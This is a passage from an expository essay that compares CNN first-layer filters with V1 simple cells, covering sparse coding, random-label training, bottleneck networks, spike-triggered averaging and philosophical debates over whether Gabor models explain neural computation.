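Efficient coding is the idea that early visual neurons represent natural scenes with as little waste as possible, given limits such as a low total firing rate. The best-known version for simple cells is sparse coding. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$ and looked for the basis functions that minimise

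$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the activities $a_i$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The function $S$ can be $|a|$ or $\log(1+a^2)$, among others, and is chosen to penalize concentrated activity less than spread-out activity. For example, activities of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same total energy, but the logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

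Training alternates between finding the best activities for each patch, with the basis functions held fixed, and changing the basis functions slightly to reduce the average value of the objective function. Olshausen and Field used 16-by-16 patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. Their 192 basis functions started out random and settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all of them became localised, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and their frequency bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5.

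Principal component analysis, an older method, doesn't produce these shapes. It looks for functions at right angles to each other that capture as much of the variance in the images as possible, and it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In natural images those correlations depend on the distance and direction between two pixels but hardly at all on where the pair is. If $C(x-x')$ is the correlation between brightness at $x$ and at $x'$, the principal components are the functions that $C$ merely rescales, and waves are such functions:

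$$\int C(x-x')\,e^{2\pi i f x'}\,dx'=\hat C(f)\,e^{2\pi i f x}$$

The components are therefore waves that extend across the whole patch, apart from some distortion at its borders.

Pairwise correlations also contain no information about phase, which is how the waves that make up an image line up. Edges depend on phase because they appear where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field noted that noise with the same mix of frequencies as natural images, but with random phases, gives principal components that look identical. That noise has no edges, so any orientation in the components can't come from the edges in natural scenes.

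The sparsity penalty depends on how the waves line up. Take a patch of 64 pixels in which one pixel has brightness 1 and the rest are 0. A code with one unit per pixel represents this patch with a single activity of 1, so with $S=|a|$ the penalty is 1. In a code made of 64 waves, the waves must add up at that pixel and cancel everywhere else. If they all contribute equally, each has an activity of 1/8, and the penalty is 8. Similarly, a short edge takes many waves to build but only a few localised, oriented functions.

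Olshausen and Field also trained the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images composed of a few isolated pixels, gratings from images composed of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from images composed of a few Gabor functions. The penalty therefore has no built-in preference for Gabor functions, and the oriented shape comes from the natural images.

### The same shape in different circuits

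A unit's activity in this model depends on the weighted sum $b_i$ of the patch with $\phi_i$, as in a first-layer unit with ReLU, but also on the activity of every unit whose basis function overlaps with its own. Suppose two basis functions have an overlap of 0.8 and the patch is an exact copy of the first. Two ordinary filters would give outputs of 1 and 0.8. With the penalty $|a|$, the sparse code gives activities close to 1 and exactly 0, because the first unit accounts for the whole patch. Such overlaps are unavoidable when there are more basis functions than the images have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case as a possible strategy of V1 in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

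A sparse-coding unit and a convolutional unit can have the same Gabor-shaped weights but different response functions. This difference could matter for the comparison with V1, because Zhu and Rozell found that competition among sparse-coding units produces contrast-invariant orientation tuning and several other effects that a single rectified filter does not easily reproduce.

Even sparse coding doesn't specify a mechanism. The original 1996 model allowed negative activities, although firing rates can't be negative, and let connections change sign during learning, which real synapses generally don't do. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* replaces it with rectified on-centre and off-centre LGN cells, separate excitatory and inhibitory connections, and feedback from the simple cells to the LGN. After training on natural images, this circuit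 also has oriented fields, along with some unoriented ones. The 1996 model lacked unoriented fields, one of the mismatches Ringach found. Olshausen and colleagues later obtained them by using many more units than pixels, and Rehn and Sommer did so by penalising the number of active units instead of their average activity. Gabor-like fields therefore emerge across these models, but the mix of shapes depends on the details of each model.

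Sparsity isn't strictly necessary either. Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2013), in *Does invariant recognition predict tuning of neurons in sensory cortex?*, used a simple learning rule in which a connection strengthens when its input and the cell's output are active together:

$$\Delta w=\gamma\,u\,(v-u\,w),\qquad u=w\cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $u$ the output and $\gamma$ the learning rate. The $-uw$ term stops the weights from growing without limit. This rule converges to the first principal component of the input, and inhibition between neighbouring cells can push their weights towards the next few components. On its own, this learning should produce extended waves. But Poggio and colleagues assumed that each cell receives the image through a Gaussian window, because its connections from the LGN are densest in the middle. The principal components of windowed images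 are approximately windowed waves, which are Gabor functions.

The simulation used 40 natural images drifting behind windows of 19 sizes and produced stripes at right angles to the direction of motion. The numbers of stripes and their relative lengths agreed broadly with data from macaques, cats and mice. However, the rule implies that antisymmetric receptive fields have fewer stripes than symmetric ones, and the recordings contradict this.

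Poggio and colleagues assume that filters are localised, while sparse coding explains why they are. The architecture of a convolutional network imposes some localisation, since an 11-pixel filter can't extend past 11 pixels, but it doesn't force the filter's weights to fade towards the border as a Gabor function's do.

### How much the task matters

An image classifier learns oriented filters even though its objective has no reconstruction error or sparsity penalty. Experiments that remove the objects or the labels suggest that the filters' usefulness for recognising objects is at most part of the reason.

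Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how sensitive a first layer is to each principal component of small image patches, averaged over all its filters. Those components are close to pure waves, so the measurements approximate a profile of sensitivity to spatial frequency. The profile is flat for random initial filters and peaks at intermediate frequencies after training. Trained profiles from copies of the same network with different random starting weights had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Correlations between two architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, were 0.80 to 0.92.

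They then gave every training image a random label, so that the network could only memorise the images. The profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from networks trained on the true labels. In another experiment they froze the first layer at its random starting values, and the deeper networks did almost as well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Training evidently produces a first layer sensitive to intermediate frequencies, but the task doesn't require one.

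Chowers and Weiss explain the profile with a simplified network that has no rectification. After $t$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$, its sensitivity to component $i$ is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta s_i^2)^t}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of that component in the images. Low frequencies are strong in natural images, so training on them finishes early and leaves a sensitivity of $1/s_i$, which is small. High frequencies are weak, so their sensitivity has only grown to about $\eta t s_i$, which is also small. The peak is in between, where $\eta t s_i^2$ is about 1.26, and it moves towards higher frequencies as training continues. With a suitable choice of $t$, the formula had a correlation of about 0.9 with the profiles of real networks trained on ImageNet.

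The labels drop out of the formula because a single component of a small patch has almost no correlation with what the photograph shows. When Chowers and Weiss created such a correlation by sorting images into classes by their energy in one component, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched. So the task can shape the first layer, but ordinary object categories have little effect on its profile.

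None of this explains why the filters resemble Gabor functions in particular. The profile shows that a layer prefers a band of frequencies, but not whether its filters are oriented or localised. Replacing the filters with suitable mixtures of each other leaves the profile unchanged, yet mixtures of Gabor filters can look like noise.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that, under random labels, the principal components of the first-layer weights align with those of the data. They then trained 70 networks on randomly labelled photographs. The pooled filters showed the predicted alignment, but it wasn't obvious in individual filters. The proof also assumes Gaussian-distributed images, which have no edges, so it can't fully explain why individual filters look like edge detectors.

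Networks can learn oriented filters without being trained on object categories. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained to recognise how far each photograph had been rotated. Its first-layer filters were mostly oriented edge filters at various frequencies, and they appeared more varied than those of an AlexNet trained on object labels. However, this comparison is by eye, and orientation is unusually useful for recognising rotations.

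Very little data may be enough to train a network's early layers. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports that a single photograph, heavily altered to produce many training examples, can train the first few layers of a standard network without labels as well as millions of labelled photographs can. Deeper layers trained on one photograph reached at most two thirds of the performance of those trained on a million. These results measure how useful the layers are, and useful layers need not have Gabor-shaped filters. The results fit the idea that early layers depend mainly on local statistics, since one detailed photograph contains thousands of edges but very few objects.

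### What changes when the architecture changes

In the visual system, receptive fields are round in the retina and LGN and become oriented in V1, whereas AlexNet has oriented filters in its first layer. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, asked whether the narrowness of the optic nerve could explain the difference. They trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Two convolutional layers represented the retina, and up to four more, followed by a classifier, represented the visual areas of the brain. Most layers had 32 feature maps, but the researchers varied the number at the model retina's output from 32 down to 1.

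With all 32 maps, the second layer had mostly oriented receptive fields. With four or fewer, it had centre-surround fields, and the oriented ones appeared in the third layer, the first of the "brain". To quantify this, Lindsey and colleagues compared each unit's response to a bar at its best angle with its response to a bar at right angles to that. In networks with one map at the bottleneck, the average ratios were:

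- 1.56 at the output of the "retina"
- 3.05 in the next layer
- 2.57 in the layer after that

Fields made of random noise had a ratio of 1.97, so the bottleneck units were rounder than chance would make them.

A bottleneck plausibly favours round filters because they treat all angles alike, whereas a single oriented filter would weaken edges at every other angle and later layers would have trouble recovering them. Once the network has many maps again, different units can respond to different angles. Consistent with this explanation, adding a second narrow layer to represent the LGN produced a second set of centre-surround fields and moved the oriented ones one layer further on. The result also held when Lindsey and colleagues dropped the weight sharing between positions, so it depends on the number of units at the bottleneck rather than the number of filter types.

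In the bottleneck networks, oriented units mostly took their input from centre-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cat. In the networks without a bottleneck, second-layer units became oriented with no centre-surround stage before them. The same task and training procedure can therefore produce oriented fields through two different sequences of steps, and we can't tell from an oriented field alone which one produced it.

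The first layer of the network Lindsey and colleagues studied does not fit well with the usual account of Gabor filters. Its filters were 9 by 9 pixels, large enough for stripes, but its receptive fields had no well-defined structure. In the later layers, as in VGG-16's, no single grid of weights describes a unit, so Lindsey and colleagues estimated each unit's receptive field from how small changes to a blank image affect the unit.

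Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, used an even simpler bottleneck, a single 11-by-11 filter followed by rectification. They put it in front of an otherwise ordinary network with 64 filters in its next layer and trained everything on greyscale CIFAR-10. The filter became round, with a bright or dark centre and an opposite surround. Its correlation with a Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard formula for LGN receptive fields, was 0.94.

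The next layer then contained oriented filters and some more complicated shapes, but no round ones. When Bertoni and colleagues removed the extra filter and retrained the network, round and oriented filters appeared together in the same layer. Some of the blobs in ordinary first layers may therefore be doing processing that the visual system does before V1. In the network with the extra filter, the oriented filters had an average correlation of 0.89 with their best Gabor fits, which leaves roughly 20% of the variance unexplained, more than for the typical cat cell. They also act on the rectified output of the round filter instead of on pixels. Adding an LGN-like stage makes the layers match the anatomy better, but the filters that resemble simple cells are no longer in the first layer.

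Olshausen and Field used a comparable stage, but they fixed it in advance. Before training, they filtered their photographs to weaken low frequencies and remove the very highest, much as centre-surround cells do. Their basis functions therefore describe filtered images, while AlexNet's filters apply to the pixels, so the two are not exact counterparts.

The number of later layers also affects which filters the first layer learns. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, trained networks with two to five layers on CIFAR-10, ten of each depth, keeping the data, task and optimiser the same. Each network had six 5-by-5 filters in its first layer. In the two-layer networks, these filters were more selective, responding weakly to most images and very strongly to a few, and they tended to favour one class of object. One filter,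 a red square on a blue background, responded more to aeroplanes than to birds. Deeper networks had more general first-layer filters.

The whole first layer changed accordingly. A linear classifier identified objects more accurately from the first-layer outputs of shallow networks, while a nonlinear classifier did better with those of deep networks. These outputs also varied along more independent dimensions in the shallow networks. When only one layer remains, the first layer's outputs must already make the classes easy to separate, whereas a deeper network can do this in later layers.

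Slapik's experiment shows that the same photographs and the same task can lead to different first layers. It doesn't show that shallow networks lack Gabor filters, because Slapik didn't measure orientation or fit Gabor functions. If a first layer is general-purpose partly because many layers follow it, then V1 and deep networks share more than natural images, since the primate visual system also has many stages after V1.

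### What the convergence supports

First-layer filters and simple cells arise separately, so a common cause is a reasonable explanation for their shared shape. The best candidate is the structure of natural images, together with units that each respond to a small region. Changing the images in the sparse-coding experiments changed the shapes, whereas training AlexNet without object labels still produced oriented filters. The resemblance is therefore decent evidence that V1 and image classifiers adapt to the same local statistics, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the same purpose, and in particular that V1 has these shapes because they are good for recognising objects.

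Engineers borrowed small receptive fields and layered processing from the visual cortex, so a network's filters were bound to be local. The match in orientation is more informative than the match in locality because engineers didn't build orientation in.

Many different mechanisms produce Gabor-like fields, so finding these fields in V1 is weak evidence for any one of them. Competing sparse-coding units, a simple learning rule with Gaussian-windowed inputs and rectified convolutional units all produce oriented fields, and so do networks with and without a centre-surround stage. To illustrate with made-up percentages, suppose mechanism A produces Gabor-like fields 90% of the time and mechanism B 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, finding such fields multiplies the odds of A over B by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. If the odds were even before, A now has a probability of 53%.

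More specific features can distinguish the candidates better. The failed prediction about symmetric and antisymmetric fields counts against the simple learning rule, even though its filters look right. The shortage of blobs counted against the original sparse-coding model but not against its later versions. Responses to overlapping patterns should be even more useful, because units that compete to represent an image respond differently from units that filter it independently, even when their weights are identical.

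## What a measured linear shape can establish about a computation

A first-layer filter is a list of weights that anyone with the network's file can read. The network multiplies pixels by exactly these weights when it processes an image, so a picture of the filter shows one part of the computation. The file also contains the bias, and the code contains the output function.

Light affects a simple cell through photoreceptors, ganglion cells and LGN cells, and neighbouring cortical neurons also act on it. No single synapse has strength $w_i$, so researchers cannot measure the weights directly. Instead, they show the animal many images, record the cell's spikes, and calculate how its firing depends on the light at each point. The resulting map can recover the weights if the cell computes a weighted sum followed by a fixed output function. However, the same calculation produces a map even if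 the cell does something else, and that map can look just as much like a Gabor function.

A figure that shows an AlexNet filter beside a cat cell's receptive field pairs a component of the network with an estimate made from the cell's responses. How much the estimate reveals about the cell's computation depends on the method used to produce it.

### Reverse correlation

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives a self-contained account of the usual method. The animal, or an isolated piece of its retina, views a flickering checkerboard in which every square gets a new random brightness at every time step. The brightnesses come from a Gaussian distribution and are independent of each other. Let $s_t$ be the list of contrasts (departures from the average brightness) shown just before time $t$, and let $f_t$ be the number of spikes at time $t$.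 The map is

$$a=\frac{\sum_t s_t f_t}{\sum_t f_t}$$

which is the average of the stimuli that came just before a spike. Neuroscientists call it the spike-triggered average.

The list $s_t$ covers recent time as well as space. For a coarse display of 256 squares, three colours and 15 time steps, it needs 11,520 numbers. The measured shape is a short film, and people usually compare a single frame of it with a network filter. For one on-centre ganglion cell from a macaque, the frame 45 milliseconds before a spike had a bright spot with a faint dark surround. Further back, the film faded to grey at about 200 milliseconds before the spike.

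Chichilnisky shows that this average recovers the filter of any linear-nonlinear unit, up to scale. Suppose the cell's average response is $R(s)=N(w\cdot s)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $N$ is any fixed output function. Gaussian noise of this kind has no preferred direction, so two stimuli with the same overall strength are equally likely. Now take any stimulus $s$ and reflect it across the line through $w$ to get a partner $s^*$:

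- The two stimuli are equally likely, because reflection doesn't change their strength.
- They evoke the same average response, because $w\cdot s=w\cdot s^*$.
- Their sum points along $w$, because the parts at right angles to $w$ cancel.

Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole average points along $w$.

The proof puts hardly any restriction on $N$, so the method is useful for neurons, which have thresholds and saturate. The method can't recover the scale of $w$, because doubling the weights and halving the sensitivity of $N$ leaves every prediction the same. It also fails if $N$ gives the same output for a positive sum and its negative, as squaring does. Each stimulus then cancels against its negative and the map is blank, as it would be for an idealised complex cell that ignores polarity.

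After estimating $w$, the experimenter can estimate $N$. Chichilnisky computes the weighted sum $a\cdot s_t$ for every moment of the recording, groups moments with similar sums, and plots the average number of spikes in each group. For ganglion cells, an S-shaped curve usually fits very well. Its three parameters are the maximum firing rate, the sensitivity, and a constant drive present even without a stimulus. The constant drive acts like a network unit's bias, and a negative value acts as a threshold.

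If someone did this to a first-layer unit of AlexNet, treating it as an unknown cell, they would recover its filter (up to scale), its bias and its rectifier, which together describe the unit completely. With a real cell, they would have to assume that its response has the form $N(w\cdot s)$.

The stimulus also matters, because the proof needs noise without a preferred direction. Suppose a cell has a threshold of 0.2 and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 at three points, and the experimenter flashes single spots of strength 1. The responses are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The weakest point disappears from the map, and the strongest looks nearly 2.7 times as strong as the middle one instead of twice as strong. Ringach suspected this distortion in maps made with spots. Gaussian noise avoids it, because a weak point can still push the sum over the threshold when other points bring it close. Photographs cause a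 different problem. Their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a plain average is blurred and researchers have to correct for it.

### What the map means for other kinds of cell

For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has a second interpretation that doesn't depend on the linear-nonlinear model. For practically any response function $R$,

$$\langle s\,R(s)\rangle=\sigma^2\,\langle\nabla R(s)\rangle$$

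where the angle brackets mean an average over the noise and $\nabla R$ is the list of slopes, one for each point in the image. A slope here is how much the response would change if that point became slightly brighter. The formula follows from integration by parts, since the slope of the Gaussian density is the density itself times $-s/\sigma^2$.

The map of any cell is its average slope over the noise images, multiplied by the variance and divided by its average firing rate. For a linear-nonlinear cell, the slopes are $N'(w\cdot s)\,w$. They vary in size from image to image but always have the same pattern, so their average has that pattern too. For another kind of cell, the pattern of slopes may change completely between images, and the average doesn't show these changes.

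*Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft textbook chapter, states that the filter calculated from the spike-triggered average gives the best linear estimate of the firing rate. This is true whether or not the cell is linear, just as a curve has a best-fitting straight line, so measuring the filter doesn't show that the cell is linear.

### Two units with the same map

The smallest example needs only two inputs. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). They could be the contrasts in the upper and lower halves of a vertical excitatory stripe. Two units receive them:

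$$A=\max(0,\,u+v),\qquad B=\sqrt{\max(0,u)\,\max(0,v)}$$

Unit A is an ordinary first-layer unit with equal weights and no bias. Unit B multiplies its inputs, so it outputs zero unless both are positive.

To compare their maps, it is enough to average each input times the response. The spike-triggered average also divides by the unit's mean response, which changes the size of a map but not its shape. For unit A, the slope with respect to $u$ is 1 whenever $u+v$ is positive, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Its map is therefore (0.5, 0.5). For unit B the inputs are independent, so the average splits into two factors:

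$$\langle uB\rangle=\big\langle\max(0,u)^{3/2}\big\rangle\,\big\langle\max(0,v)^{1/2}\big\rangle\approx0.430\times0.411\approx0.18$$

The exact value is $\sqrt2/8$. By symmetry the other entry is the same, so the map is about (0.18, 0.18). Up to scale, A and B have identical receptive fields, but they don't compute the same thing:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Map | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.18, 0.18) |
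| Response to (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Response to (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Response to (3, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Variance explained by the best weighted sum | 73% | 48% |
| Variance explained after adding the best output curve | 100% | 80% |

Unit A gives the same output for a line through both halves of the stripe as for a spot of twice the contrast in one half. Unit B responds to the line but not to the spot. Its sensitivity to each input also depends on the image. At (1, 1), a small increase in either input has the same effect, but at (4, 1), a small increase in the weaker input has four times the effect of the same increase in the stronger one. The weights in Unit B's map are equal because they average over cases like these and their mirror images.

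The last row of the table is worrying because a wrong model would look like a success. If an experimenter assumed that B was a linear-nonlinear unit and followed Chichilnisky's procedure with plenty of data, the fitted model would explain 80% of the variance in B's responses to the noise. Yet it would predict about 0.71 for both (1, 1) and (2, 0), when the true responses are 1 and 0, respectively.

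Some other standard tests would not expose B either. If a bar or grating runs parallel to the stripe, it has the same contrast in both halves, so $u=v$ and B's response is exactly half of A's, which makes the two units indistinguishable apart from the arbitrary scale. The 1978 test of linearity compared gratings with bars, and a cell that added up light across its stripes but multiplied along them would pass it if the gratings and bars were parallel to the stripes. The experimenter has to light only part of a stripe, or cross it with something else, to see the difference.

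Better analysis of the same recordings can also reveal it. In the noise, the difference between the inputs, $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, has a variance of 1. When the stimuli are weighted by how strongly they excite unit A, the variance is still 1, because A's response depends only on the sum of its inputs. For unit B it falls to about 0.41, because B responds mostly when its inputs are similar. Neuroscientists look for such changes with spike-triggered covariance, which measures the spread of the stimuli before each spike as well as their average. Other methods look for hidden parts directly. Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, model a neuron as a weighted combination of rectified subunits and infer the subunits by sorting the stimuli that preceded spikes into overlapping clusters. The ambiguity between A and B comes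 from using only the average, and the Gabor fits of Jones and Palmer and of Ringach start from averages.

A and B are toy models, but the same thing can happen in a full-sized model of a simple cell. The CORF model multiplies the responses of aligned model LGN cells, and its map has the two elongated regions of a typical simple cell. Azzopardi and Petkov (2012) point out in *A CORF computational model of a simple cell* that one cannot get the model's response by applying this map to an image as a set of weights.

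None of this suggests that real simple cells multiply. The maps are compatible with multiplication and with addition, so they can't settle the question.

### What a threshold does to orientation tuning

Reverse correlation also produces maps of the same shape for linear-nonlinear units that differ only in their thresholds. With Gaussian noise, raising a rectified unit's threshold makes it respond less often, which rescales the map. But the threshold strongly affects how the unit responds to edges at different angles.

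Suppose the weighted sum for an edge of contrast $c$, turned $a$ degrees from the preferred orientation, is

$$d=c\,\exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2\times20^2}\right)$$

and the unit's output is $\max(0,\,d-T)$. The unit responds as long as $d$ is greater than $T$. Taking logarithms and solving for the angle gives

$$|a|<20\sqrt{2\ln(c/T)}$$

With $T=0.2$, the unit doesn't respond below a contrast of 0.2. It responds out to 18 degrees on either side at a contrast of 0.3, and out to 36 degrees at a contrast of 1. The width at half the peak response also increases, from 12 degrees on either side to 20, and this widening with contrast is called the iceberg effect.

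If $T=0$, the output is $d$ and contrast multiplies the whole curve, so the response falls to half its peak at 23.5 degrees at any contrast. Azzopardi and Petkov object to the Gabor model because without a threshold it responds to an edge at any angle except exactly 90 degrees from the preferred one, and with a threshold its tuning widens as contrast rises. Tuning in the cat's cortex hardly widens with contrast.

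In a network unit, the bias is $-T$. Two units with identical Gabor filters can therefore have different tuning:

- With a negative bias, the unit ignores weak edges, and its tuning widens with contrast.
- With no bias, the width stays the same.
- With a positive bias, the unit is active even when the image is blank, and its tuning appears to sharpen. If the bias is 0.2, the response at right angles is 40% of the peak at a contrast of 0.3 but only 17% at a contrast of 1.

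A comparison of a first layer with V1 on this property should include the biases, which pictures of filters leave out. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output during training, the bias may be in the normalisation step instead of the convolution, but it has the same effect after training.

Even a unit whose stored bias is zero can have an effective threshold. If a patch has average brightness $m$ (after any preprocessing) and a pattern $p$ of contrast $c$, the weighted sum is

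$$\sum_i w_i(m+c\,p_i)=m\sum_i w_i+c\sum_i w_ip_i$$

The term with $m$ doesn't change with contrast, so it acts as a bias. It is tiny for the textbook Gabor function but not for blob-like filters. Their tuning could widen or narrow with contrast, depending on how bright the patch is.

A threshold is easier to find than unit B's multiplication because it is part of $N$, which the second stage of reverse correlation estimates. But that estimate comes from noise at one overall strength. Chichilnisky reports that for ganglion cells $N$ usually curves upwards, and that with stronger noise it often begins to level off. A curve measured with weak noise may therefore be a poor guide to how the cell responds to high contrast.

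### Does a Gabor model explain anything?

The two-unit example shows that a model can have the right shape and predict fairly well without performing the right steps. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how valuable such a model is. The dispute is partly about the word "explain", but the two sides would also look for different evidence before accepting that a network filter and a simple cell are doing the same thing.

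Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, take the strictest view. They argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Otherwise it only redescribes what happens. Under this model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) constraint, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisation in the real system, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components.

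Their main reason is that a flexible enough curve will fit almost any set of measurements, and may predict new ones, without anything in it standing for a cause. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applies the same distinction to computational models in general, and holds that it explains how neuroscientists refine their models by adding mechanisms as they discover them. Units A and B illustrate the concern. If A is the model and B the cell, their responses to the noise have a correlation of 0.87, so A accounts for 75% of the variance in B. But if an experimenter shows the pattern (1, 1) and silences the pathway that carries $v$, the model predicts that the response will fall by half, while the cell's response falls to zero.

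Kaplan and Craver discuss the difference-of-Gaussians model of round receptive fields, but their verdict should also apply to the Gabor model, which is similar. The Gabor function describes both simple cells and first-layer filters, but its wavelength, phase and aspect ratio don't correspond to any part of a neuron or circuit. A network stores only the weights, so it has no component that holds a wavelength either.

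The linear-nonlinear equation satisfies 3M for a first-layer unit, at least at the level of arithmetic, because every $w_i$ is a stored number and the computer carries out the multiplication, addition and rectification. For a simple cell, $w_i$ summarizes every route from a point in the image to the cell, and no single component corresponds to it. On Kaplan and Craver's view, the same equation can therefore explain the network unit but only describe the cell.

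*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction within networks. It defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which refer to what is really in the network. It contrasts these with explanations that help people understand or predict a system but may use idealisations that correspond to nothing in it. By that standard, the weights and the rectifier are the mechanism, and the label "Gabor filter" is an aid to understanding it.

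### Explaining a shape by what it is for

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that explanations in computational neuroscience need not all be mechanistic. Some models explain why a neuron has a certain property by describing the information-processing task the property serves. Biophysical detail is irrelevant to this kind of explanation, so adding more would not improve it.

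The Gabor model is one of Chirimuuta's two main cases, chosen because it fails 3M completely. Chirimuuta accepts that no parameter in the formula refers to a part of the circuit. But the model can still help explain why simple cells have elongated, striped fields, because such fields keep joint uncertainty about position and spatial frequency low. Chirimuuta's test, which mechanists also accept, is that a good explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. If V1 had no need for information about spatial frequency, we would expect its fields to have evolved or developed to minimise uncertainty about position alone.

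The other case, divisive normalisation, shows why someone might want explanations at this level. In 1994 Carandini and Heeger proposed that the division comes from a type of inhibition that makes the cell's membrane leakier. Later recordings counted against this mechanism. For example, drugs that block the relevant inhibition did not abolish cross-orientation suppression. Carandini and Heeger kept the equation, and by 2012 they were describing normalisation as a computation that many neural systems perform through several different mechanisms, from the fruit fly's sense of smell to the primate visual cortex. In Chirimuuta's view, a search for a single correct mechanism would miss what these systems have in common. Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* uses a different kind of mathematical model to argue that the mechanist framework can't accommodate every explanation in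 the field.

This helps in thinking about Gabor filters in brains and networks, because the two can share an explanation without sharing a mechanism. But the particular explanation is weaker than the general strategy, because low uncertainty doesn't require stripes and training an image classifier doesn't explicitly reward low uncertainty. The sparse-coding experiments answer Chirimuuta's "what if" question more convincingly, because the learned shapes changed when Olshausen and Field changed the training images.

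Chirimuuta also compares the two kinds of explanation to a distinction in evolutionary biology between the causes of a trait's evolution and the processes that produce the trait in an individual. A coding explanation is of the first kind. It can explain why two systems have filters of the same shape, but it leaves open how either system responds to images outside the coding task, such as a pair of crossed gratings. So even if the coding explanation is entirely right, it supports only the claim that the filters have the same linear shape.

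### When a network counts as a mechanism

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, take a position between these two. They still require a model to map onto a mechanism, but argue that the mapping can be quite abstract. Experimenters who average spikes over time and over repeated trials discard most of the biological detail, and nobody thinks this stops them from studying mechanisms. Cao and Yamins therefore add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

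One condition is that the model must produce the behaviour of interest when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This prevents a modeller from leaving out too much. A diagram of boxes and arrows, for example, fails the condition because it can't recognise a photograph.

The other condition concerns how researchers match model units to neurons. No two monkeys have the same brain, so researchers need to explain a population of brains. Cao and Yamins propose finding out what kind of mathematical transformation is needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's, and allowing only that kind when predicting neurons from model units. In higher visual areas, neuroscientists often allow any linear combination of units. This would be too permissive in V1, because linearly mixing Gabor filters can produce a set of units that contains no Gabor filters, whereas simple cells are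 found reliably in every animal. Cao and Yamins think individual units can probably be matched to individual neurons in V1.

Cao and Yamins discuss a network model of a single neuron that they conclude is predictively adequate but not mechanistic. The seven-layer network can learn to reproduce the input-output behavior of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, as simulated in a detailed biophysical model. But its layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, and its weights have no physical meaning.

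The Gabor model of V1, by contrast, is one of their positive examples. It runs on any image, it predicts V1 responses "well, but not perfectly", and each unit's activity maps directly onto a neuron's firing rate. They limit the claim to neurons that the model predicts adequately. They also call the linear-nonlinear unit a provisional abstraction, which neuroscientists could replace without changing the rest of the argument.

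It is hard to see why the Gabor model should pass so easily when the seven-layer network fails. Cao and Yamins treat the retina and LGN as integral parts of the system they want to explain, but the Gabor model goes from pixels to V1 in one step, so only its outputs have counterparts in the brain. Their best reply is probably that the right amount of detail depends on the capacity being explained, since they say that a model adequate for a coarse description may not be adequate for a finer one. One step may be enough to predict firing rates for ordinary images reasonably well. But if the capacity includes contrast-invariant tuning and cross-orientation suppression, the plain Gabor model's predictions are wrong, whether or not it also has to represent the LGN.

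Under 3M++, a striped first-layer filter is therefore a candidate for a mechanistic model of a simple cell, but its shape can't qualify it, because the unit's responses have to match the cell's. Cao and Yamins would judge the match against how well one animal's responses predict another's, since it would be unfair to expect a model to predict better than a second animal does. The test has to include images on which the rival computations disagree. If matching cells in two animals had a correlation of 0.85 on Gaussian noise, unit A, with its 0.87, would pass a noise-only test as a model of unit B, even though it is wrong about every pattern that lights only half of the stripe.

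Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, turn this proposal into a procedure in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). They look for the strictest set of functions that can accurately map responses between animals, then use it to map from model to brain and from brain to model. Most comparisons of Gabor filters with simple cells go in at most one direction, by looking for a filter that resembles a given cell. Mapping in the reverse direction would also require predicting each of the network's units, including its colour-contrast filters, from V1 neurons.

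## Recordings from the thalamus and cortex, and the anatomical objection

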